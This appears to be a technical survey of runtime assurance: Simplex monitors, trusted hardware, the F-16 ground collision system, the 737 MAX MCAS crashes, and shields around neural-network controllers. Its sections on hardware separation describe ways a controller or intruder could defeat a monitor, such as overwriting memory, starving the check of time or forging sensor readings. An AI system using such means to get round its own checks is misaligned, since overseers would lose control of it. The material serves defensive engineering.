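The guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is correct. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The rule for the 0.1-second monitor still allows the advanced controller to continue at 11.5 metres from the wall, but the car needs almost 22. If the car accelerates until the next check, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s, even if the safe controller then brakes as hard as it can.

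Damage can have the same effect as a wet road. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes a pendulum cart whose damaged wheels have more friction than the design assumed. It adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine is departing from its model, and the system switches controllers if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The safe controller is also built to tolerate such changes. This relaxes the assumption but doesn't remove it, because the designers still need to know in advance how large the departures can be. For some chemical processes nobody has a precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may then have to find the recoverable region by experiment. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the experiments identify that region.

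The state measurements have to be trustworthy. Engineers can allow for an error of known size. If the distance sensor may be off by half a metre, for example, they add half a metre to the margin. But they can't allow for a sensor that might report any value, like the Therac-25's saturated ion chambers. Crenshaw points out that the early pendulum system couldn't have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. She also worked on a laboratory fleet of model cars that were colliding with each other. After she redesigned the vision system using the Simplex approach, it reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time in trials. It also reported how confident it was, so that the other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain. The safety proof holds only if the system recognises the remaining reports as doubtful.

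The safe controller has to be verified, but in practice it often isn't. Maderbacher and colleagues write that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified controller and a correct switching rule, and that the guarantee is lost without the verification. The proof is hard because it has to cover unlimited time. Reachability calculations slightly overestimate the set of states the machine could reach at each step, and the errors can build up until the analysis no longer shows that the machine stays within bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a disagreement about how much to verify. One school relies on verifying the safe controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while another makes no assumptions about the safe controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous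 CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof.

The checks have to happen on time. Suppose engineers set the car's margin for a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor then stalls for a full second. A car that was 11.5 metres from the wall can be half a metre from it by the next check, moving at 12 m/s. Abdi and colleagues reduce this risk by changing the order of the steps. In each cycle, the safe controller runs first and places its command in the output buffer. The advanced controller then computes its own command. The switching rule runs last and replaces the safe command only if the advanced one passes the check. If the advanced controller hangs or the check doesn't finish, the machine carries out the safe command.

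Finally, the advanced controller must be able to influence the switch only through the commands it proposes. The proof fails if that controller can overwrite the safe controller's memory, use up the processor time the check needs, or falsify the measurements. In the 1995 design, each subsystem normally ran in its own area of memory, and the safety units could have priority on the processor. But those protections depend on the operating system, which is a large, unverified program.

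### Moving the trusted parts to separate hardware

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) says the early designs kept both controllers and the switching rule in application software. An operating system crash could therefore disable all of them at once, including the safe controller, which is a common-cause failure. But one of the 1995 prototypes used three computers. One controlled the machine while the other two monitored that computer. If the majority judged that it had broken the rules, another computer replaced it within two sampling periods. Sha and colleagues report that this design withstood attacks by someone with full administrator rights on the controlling computer.

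*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) describes a system split between two kinds of hardware. The advanced controller stayed on an ordinary microprocessor, while the safe controller and switching rule moved to a dedicated chip whose circuits implement them directly. The design tolerated faults that the researchers injected into the pendulum's control software and operating system. They also built a heart pacemaker this way.

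Mohan and colleagues then used this division to defend against attackers. They were responding to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors far outside their normal speeds while the operators' displays showed nothing wrong. In their design, the trusted chip still monitors the physical state, but it also times the control program. Such programs do the same work every cycle and take nearly the same time to do it, so inserted code causes a detectable delay. On a test pendulum, the chip detected timing changes of 0.6 microseconds, which is sensitive enough to catch an intrusion well before the pendulum starts to tip. If an attacker gets past the timing check, the ordinary switching rule still protects the machine.

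The design requires that only authorised engineers have access to the chip, that the control program be simple and regular, and that updates be rare and never remote. The restriction on updates departs sharply from the original purpose of Simplex, although Mohan and colleagues say the architecture can still support safe upgrades of the advanced controller.

The chip also needs its own connection to the sensors. If its measurements pass through the main computer first, an intruder on that computer can replace them with false readings that make the machine look healthy.

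Abdi and colleagues went back to a single processor. If a safe controller doesn't finish when expected, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer, which reloads its software from memory that can't change while the machine is running. This works if the restart is quick enough for the controller to still meet its deadline. The design protects against less than a separate chip does, because it assumes that a fault can stop the trusted software from producing output but can't alter its logic or output. It therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who tampers with that software.

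### When to hand control back

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the usual answer, which is to return control once the machine is safe and stable. Stability isn't necessary for safety alone. The induction covers any number of handovers, so the system could apply the same test at every check and hand control back as soon as the machine passes.

The car is never in danger, but the ride might be unpleasant. In one example, the car with the 1-second monitor starts 25 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with an advanced controller that always accelerates. The car needs 25.4 metres, so the safe controller brakes. One second later the car is 17.5 metres away at 5 m/s and needs only 10.9 metres, so the advanced controller takes over again and accelerates. At the next check the car is too close again. Control switches six times in six seconds, and the car stops one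 metre from the wall.

Engineers can prevent such flip-flopping by setting a stricter test for handing control back than for taking it over. For example, the advanced controller might return only once the car has twice the required distance. They can also make the safe controller stay in charge for a minimum time. Both remedies increase the time spent under the slower controller.

How often this matters depends on the recoverable region. The switching rule can use only the states that engineers have proved the safe controller can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that the way engineers characterise the region constrains the switching logic. Foo's slides suggest that the safe controller won't restrict the advanced one, because the safe controller can generally stabilise the machine over a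 wider range of states. That may be true of the states it can actually handle, but not necessarily of those it has been proved to handle.

Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region while the machine is running. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the safe controller takes over. The software then analyses whether the safe controller could have handled the resulting state. If it can prove this, it adds the state to the region and doesn't interfere the next time. If it can't, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the machine back from that state, and adds the sequence to the safe controller as a patch. The researchers tested the method on simulated racing cars, among other examples.

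These tests check only the machine's state, so they don't show whether the advanced controller is fit to resume control. Handing control back quickly makes sense after a gust of wind, but after a bad upgrade the same bug will probably trigger the switch again. In that case, the machine will get more done if the old program keeps control until someone has fixed the new one.

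## Automatic overrides in the F-16 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the F-16 fighter, the unverified controller is the pilot rather than a program, as it was in the Simplex examples. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could also act against its pilots, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

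### Pulling up at the last moment

Engineers built Auto GCAS to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such accidents.

In the presentation *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog (2009), the project's manager at NASA, explains how the system works. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.

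The software also scans a stored map of ground heights around the expected path. It divides the scanned area into bands by distance and builds a simple profile of the terrain ahead from the highest point in each band. It then compares the recovery path with this profile, allowing for errors in both. If the path would pass too close to the ground, an autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.

An F-16 diving at a mountain therefore doesn't trigger the system as long as a pull-up would still clear the peak. This is roughly how the recoverable region works in Simplex, with the automatic pull-up as the safe controller. The last moment for a pull-up can come well above the ground. Popular Science reports two cases in which the system saved pilots who had passed out, one at about 2,600 feet and the other at about 4,000. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the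 recovery.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system should manoeuvre the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain that this won't make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The order makes sense because fighter pilots routinely fly low and dive at targets, and they would soon distrust a system that kept interrupting them. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on bringing the system to light aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note that civilian pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too easily.

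The first requirement also reverses a Simplex default. In the design by Abdi and colleagues, the safe controller's command goes through if the check doesn't finish. LeClair and colleagues instead recommend that Auto GCAS go into standby if its position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor, which leaves the pilot in control. A competent pilot with no ground protection is usually safer than an autopilot pulling up on bad data. However, the system can't protect a pilot who passes out while the data are poor.

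### Nuisance activations and the record in service

LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false alarm. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but the recovery is inappropriate or unnecessary, usually because it comes too early. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a wrong height in the terrain database or a serious error in the predicted path. A nuisance activation mostly wastes the pilot's time, while an erroneous one can endanger a safe aircraft.

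The F-16 test team measured how early the system acts using available reaction time, the number of seconds a recovery could have been delayed and still cleared the ground. Skoog explains that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for differences in speed, dive angle and aircraft performance. On some runs, the crew aimed the aircraft at a mountain and waited for the system to act, while staff in a control room stood ready to call an abort. The first runs left at least four seconds of reaction time. The team then reduced this to three seconds, then two, then a minimum of 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

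The testers also flew low without trying to crash, to see whether the system would interrupt them. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. A Lockheed engineer said that on the final flight the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers kept adjusting the predictions and altitude buffers after 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

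The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. The counts are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they leave out unnecessary activations and crashes it failed to prevent, so they can't provide a false alarm rate or a miss rate. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, but this describes what the system is capable of, and the counts alone can't confirm it.

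### From one system to a standard

In aviation, runtime assurance means pairing a monitor with a verified backup when a function can't be certified in the usual way. Slagel, White and colleagues describe Simplex as one form of runtime assurance in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*.

The main industry standard is ASTM International's F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for drones. It calls the unverified part the complex function and the verified alternative the recovery function. An appendix uses ground collision avoidance as an example and treats the pilot as the unverified part, because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated.

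The standard requires the monitor to:

- continuously evaluate the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both;
- detect behaviour indicating that the aircraft will leave a safe state;
- activate a suitable recovery function once a set threshold is passed;
- select exactly one source of commands at any time.

The recovery function must have its commands ready when the monitor selects it, accept only validated data, and keep the aircraft within limits that the designers set in advance. The monitor's threshold has to lie inside those limits, because a recovery takes time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison with the 2017 edition, preserves an older passage that breaks this time down:

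$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{input}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{start}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}}.$$

The terms are the times needed to process sensor data, decide, start the recovery function and complete the manoeuvre. If the aircraft could reach a limit in less than $t_{\text{total}}$, the monitor has waited too long.

Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{R_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe. The covered conditions are

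$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

Every condition in $D$ has at least one working monitor and one working recovery function. The standard forbids relying on the system outside $D$. The formula leaves out timing, so designers must check separately that, in each condition, the monitor detects trouble early enough for the available recovery function to work.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues add in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires. If a failure of the complex function could destroy the aircraft, engineers have to build the monitor to the strictest standard. The savings come from not having to certify the complex function itself.

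Unlike Skoog's list, the standard requires safety but only recommends an acceptable false alarm rate. One reason may be that a drone has no pilot on board to become annoyed and turn the system off. The 2017 edition did warn that false alarms undermine users' confidence.

### MCAS and the single sensor

According to AirlineRatings, Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

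MCAS relied on sensor readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so lowering the nose is the right response. But lowering the nose because a faulty sensor reads too high can push an aircraft that was flying normally into the ground.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). The official investigation, summarised in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that the aircraft had a faulty, recently installed angle-of-attack sensor. The crew of the previous flight had similar problems, but the defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. On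 Flight 610, the faulty sensor was MCAS's only source of data. The crew struggled to control the aircraft's pitch and eventually lost control.

Less than five months later, on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. EAIB's *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), a summary of the Ethiopian investigation, describes the sequence of events. Immediately after take-off, the captain's control column began shaking continuously to warn of a stall. The aircraft then pitched down four times without a command from the crew. They did not recover from the fourth, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off. The investigators attributed the loss of control to MCAS acting on a false reading from one sensor.

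The official bodies disagree on other points. In its published comments, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blames the false reading on an object, probably a bird, knocking off the sensor's vane. It also disputes the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the second crash. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions poor pilot training among the problems they found. The design still let a single false reading set off MCAS again and again, whatever damaged the sensor and however well the crew knew the system.

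MCAS was a handling aid that added its own command to the pilots'. It was not a Simplex monitor, because it had no verified safe controller to hand the aircraft to, had no calculated set of recoverable states, and did not check whether the pilots' commands were dangerous. It is relevant to monitors because it could act against the pilots based on a single unchecked input.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, compares their readings and keeps MCAS from acting if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the control column. The ASTM standard likewise requires consistency checks on all data that reach the monitor, such as comparing independent measurements. Auto GCAS mostly uses sensors already on the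 aircraft, so it isn't fully independent either. But Skoog's design checks the integrity of the data before the system requests a recovery and again before the autopilot flies it.

### Acting late or early

A monitor that waits longer before taking control causes fewer nuisance activations, because in many apparent emergencies the pilot is about to pull up and only needs time to do so. Waiting also leaves less room for errors in the predicted path or the terrain map. A monitor can wait longer if its recovery maneuver is more powerful.

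Suppose an aircraft diving at angle $\gamma$ and speed $v$ pulls up at a steady $n$ g without changing speed. It loses a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

before it levels off. At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 130 metres and a 2 g pull-up about 510 metres. The aircraft descends 100 metres every second, so the gentler recovery has to begin almost four seconds earlier. During those four seconds, an alert pilot might have pulled up anyway.

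This could be a problem for light aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, although it helps that they fly much more slowly than fighters. In about 61 hours of test flights, LeClair and colleagues found that a civilian system could use a gentler pull-up than expected if it could also choose between several escape routes. For example, an aircraft that cannot climb over a ridge may be able to turn into a valley.

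They also suggest how long an automatic override can wait before intervening. US Air Force test teams treat more than eight seconds of reaction time as routine and less than 2.5 as high risk. For an unaware or disoriented civilian pilot, the report accepts intervention with four to ten seconds left. These figures rest on test experience and limited flight data, and the report acknowledges that nobody has statistically validated the risk levels behind them.

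Waiting helps when the uncertainty is about what the pilot will do next, but it helps much less when a sensor is broken. A short delay can filter out a momentary glitch, but on the Ethiopian flight the false stall warning began at take-off and continued, so MCAS would have received the same wrong reading if it had waited several more seconds. A second, independent measurement would have been far more useful.

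Repeated activations can also indicate that something is wrong. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard suggested treating repeated recoveries on one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was faulty. On the 737 MAX, however, the repeated activations came from a fault in the protective function's own input. Determining whether the controller or the monitor is at fault therefore requires evidence beyond the number of interventions.

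### The monitor as a hazard

An alarm that sounds at the wrong moment can distract a pilot, but a monitor with control of the aircraft can crash it. LeClair and colleagues draw this lesson from the 737 MAX. They argue that showing how many collisions Auto GCAS would prevent isn't enough, because designers must also account for the collisions it could cause. For this they borrow the risk ratio from systems that keep aircraft from hitting each other:

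$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{U + F + I}{C}.$$

$C$ is the number of collisions expected without the system. With the system, $U$ is the number its design leaves it unable to prevent, $F$ is the number in which it tries to recover the aircraft and fails, and $I$ is the number it causes. A ratio below one means the system makes flying safer overall.

The report proposes different limits for different failures:

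| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

The limits are stricter for creating a danger than for failing to remove one. A failed recovery usually leaves the pilot no worse off, since the aircraft was already about to crash, but a mistaken activation can endanger a pilot who was flying safely.

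Even under the strictest limit, safety depends heavily on pilots recovering from erroneous activations. The report gives a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 hours of US general aviation. At the en-route limit, dangerous erroneous activations would be about as common as all fatal accidents. If flights into terrain made up a tenth of those accidents, for example, and the system prevented every one, pilots would have to recover from more than 90% of the dangerous activations to keep the risk ratio below one.

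The design therefore needs to make recovery as easy as possible. LeClair and colleagues want the pilot to get a clear alert and be able to disconnect the system immediately. They also want the autopilot's limits to be separate from Auto GCAS, so that a bad command can move the aircraft only at the autopilot's normal rates. Suppressing activations during take-off and landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground and the pilot has little time to react, would prevent many of the most dangerous false alarms. But it would also remove protection from real collisions in those phases, which would move those collisions into $U$.

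Flight tests can't show that a system meets the strictest limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous erroneous activation, nearly 5,000 times as long as the test campaign for the light aircraft. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations. These can explore rare combinations of faults, but their results depend on how well engineers have modelled the aircraft, its sensors and the terrain.

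They also limit their argument for tolerating some failures to systems like Auto GCAS, which intervene when a catastrophe is already likely. A monitor that often overrides normal operation has many more chances to cause harm, and each override is less likely to prevent a disaster.

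## Learned controllers under a safety monitor

The Simplex proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network and the guarantee still holds, provided the proof's other assumptions do. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student can drive badly as long as the instructor can step in.

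But a network brings new difficulties. It may still be learning while the monitor corrects it, and the corrections can change what it learns. It may also rely on camera images, which a monitor can't interpret with a few lines of verified code.

### Computing the safe set

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and some of the actions it tries will be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) protect the controller with a shield, a program that blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation of a safety rule, now or later. Engineers compute the shield before training from the safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

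The main step is to find the states from which the controller can still avoid a violation. For example, a robot drives towards a wall and can't reverse. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed in cells per step, from 0 to 3. At each step the controller raises or lowers the speed by one or keeps it the same, and the robot then moves as many cells as its new speed. The floor is slippery, so a moving robot may slide one cell further.

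Start with all the states in which the robot hasn't hit the wall, and call this set $W_0$. Then repeat

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k \,\}$$

until a round removes nothing. The table shows when each state drops out.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
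| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | safe | safe |

At speed 3 with four free cells, for example, the robot survives the next step if it brakes. But a slide could leave it at speed 2 with one free cell, and round 1 has already removed that state. Round 3 removes nothing, so the remaining states are the safe set. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is in this set. At speed 1 with four free cells, it blocks accelerating but allows the other two actions.

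Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the model allows. The result, which they call the winning region, is the set of states from which at least one way of acting would keep the machine safe. It is similar to the recoverable region in Simplex, but it doesn't depend on one particular safe controller.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a monitor can act too late if it intervenes only when it predicts a crash. In the corridor, a monitor that checks only for a crash on the next step would let a robot with six free cells accelerate from speed 2 to 3. That could leave the robot with two free cells, at which point it cannot avoid hitting the wall.

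Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The engineers specify only these facts and the limits on the water level. The shield computed from this specification forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres.

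The guarantee depends on the model. If the tank does something the model rules out, the calculation counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. This is mathematically reasonable, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but in a real plant it would be better to raise an alarm.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It also works on a trained controller that has no information about the shield. To reduce interference, the learner can rank several actions, and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one.

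When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the designers have to decide what reward the learner's original choice gets. They can punish the choice, which teaches the learner to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Or they can give it the reward that the replacement earned, but then unsafe choices can become part of the learner's best policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues say that with either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

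They tested shields on several simulated tasks. A network learning to drive a car round a block never crashed with a shield, and it learned faster than an unshielded network, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing how well the learner played. Each shield they timed took about two seconds or less to compute. But the tasks were small, and the shields for the grid-world tasks used exact models of the environment, which engineers rarely have outside a simulation.

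### Neural Simplex

This method of computing a shield needs a finite list of states and actions, so it suits a grid better than a rover with continuous steering. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) returned to Simplex and used a neural network as the advanced controller. They note that in early versions of Simplex, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically and retrains it in the meantime.

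While the safe controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands. The machine doesn't carry them out, but the software simulates one step of what each would have done. A command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region gets a large penalty, and any other command gets a reward based on performance. The network learns from these simulated steps. It could instead learn by copying the safe controller, but then it might also copy that controller's poor performance.

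Control returns to the network when a simulation shows that it wouldn't trigger another takeover for some time, or when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues used the distance rule for a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the safe controller took over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. It gave control back once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The difference between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

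The safe controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then let the network drive alone from 1,000 starting points, ending any run at the point where the safe controller would have taken over.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered a takeover | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
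| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million extra samples of ordinary training, probably because they focused on situations the rover got into. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the course.

The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its safe controller turns the pump off. Insulin can't be removed once given, so the recoverable region has to exclude states in which blood sugar would fall too low even with the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. On its own, it left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it never left the region in testing.

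A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), applied Neural Simplex to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The system stayed safe even when the researchers manipulated the neural controller's inputs to mislead it, as expected from the proof.

### Checking plans instead of controllers

Neural Simplex still needs a safe controller that engineers have verified in advance. Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues, removes this requirement by checking a specific plan at each step:

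1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. A planner, which may also be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands that should keep the machine safe afterwards.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the machine would stay safe forever, the monitor stores the plan and runs its first command.
4. If not, the monitor runs the next command from the last plan it accepted.

The simulation can check that a plan is safe forever by running only until it reaches a state that is clearly harmless from then on, such as a drone having landed or two aircraft flying apart in straight lines. Safety then follows by induction, because the machine starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan. If the planner fails or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan.

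In their comparison of methods, Miller and colleagues say this guarantee holds for Black-Box Simplex only if the safe controller can recover from every safe state. That seems stricter than the proof requires, since the monitor never accepts a plan just because its states are safe so far. The condition would matter for a version that checked plans only up to a fixed time.

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots crossing a circle. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7. They then simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other. The planner used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handled pairs of aircraft, so the researchers adapted them to larger groups. The monitor required at least 1,500 feet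 between aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. The monitor interfered only as much as the limit required.

It's less clear whether the largest case could run in real time. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in those two seconds, while crossing the circle took almost two minutes. Faster code or more processors would help. A late check leaves the aircraft following an old plan but doesn't endanger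 them.

### Leaning on the monitor

A learner that always has a monitor to correct it may never learn to act safely by itself. Phan and colleagues tested this by training a network to control a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the command it had proposed, and the safe controller took over only to end the run safely.

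After a million training steps, the researchers removed the corrections and tested each network from 1,000 starting points. The networks that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while those that had received penalties never did. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result, and so did replacing bad commands with random safe ones. The networks trained with replacements probably failed because they never received data about the results of their own bad commands.

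Some evidence also favours training with the monitor on. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained under a shield with agents that got one only after training. The agents trained under a shield performed better. They had learned the best strategy that the shield allowed, while the others had sometimes learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting. Penalising a learner for blocked actions can also hinder learning. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner that found the best path received no such penalties.

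These results are compatible, because Phan and colleagues tested the network alone and the others tested it together with its shield. What the network would do without the shield matters only if the shield can fail. Suppose the shield is down in one run out of 1,000. A network that makes an unrecoverable mistake in every run will fail once in 1,000 runs. One that makes such a mistake in eight runs out of 1,000, like the retrained rover, will fail about eight times in a million runs, provided the outages are unrelated to its mistakes.

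Penalising blocked proposals therefore seems worth some loss of performance when a monitor outage would be dangerous. Testing the network without the monitor in simulation also makes sense, because their combined safety record doesn't show how much of the safety depends on the monitor. But a penalty based on the monitor's blocks trains the network to avoid only what the monitor can detect.

### When the monitor depends on perception

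All these monitors need to know the state of the machine and its surroundings. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and Musau and colleagues assume that their model car drives on a known track. In an unfamiliar environment, the monitor needs sensors to find obstacles. The most capable software for interpreting camera images is a neural network, so the monitor may end up relying on the kind of component it was supposed to guard against.

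Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, avoided this by giving the monitor simpler sensors. They ran two isolated systems on one computer board, one with the neural network and the other with the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to the motors. In their first test, on a real pendulum, the monitor measured the pendulum's angles directly. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network started to lose control, the safe controller took over and steadied it.

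The pendulum's monitor used an ellipsoid as its recoverable region but checked only the current state, not where the next command might lead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because each control cycle had little spare time and computing power, the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the design works, but the proof doesn't cover the pendulum's monitor.

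Their second test used a rover driving along a corridor. The monitor used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and only the advanced controller had access to the camera. The monitor limited the rover's speed near obstacles, and at close range it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. The researchers set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

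*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that distance alone doesn't always show whether an obstacle matters to a self-driving car. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a conventional LiDAR detector checks for obstacles that the learned perception has missed. Geometry guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle whose height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers use this guarantee to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time.

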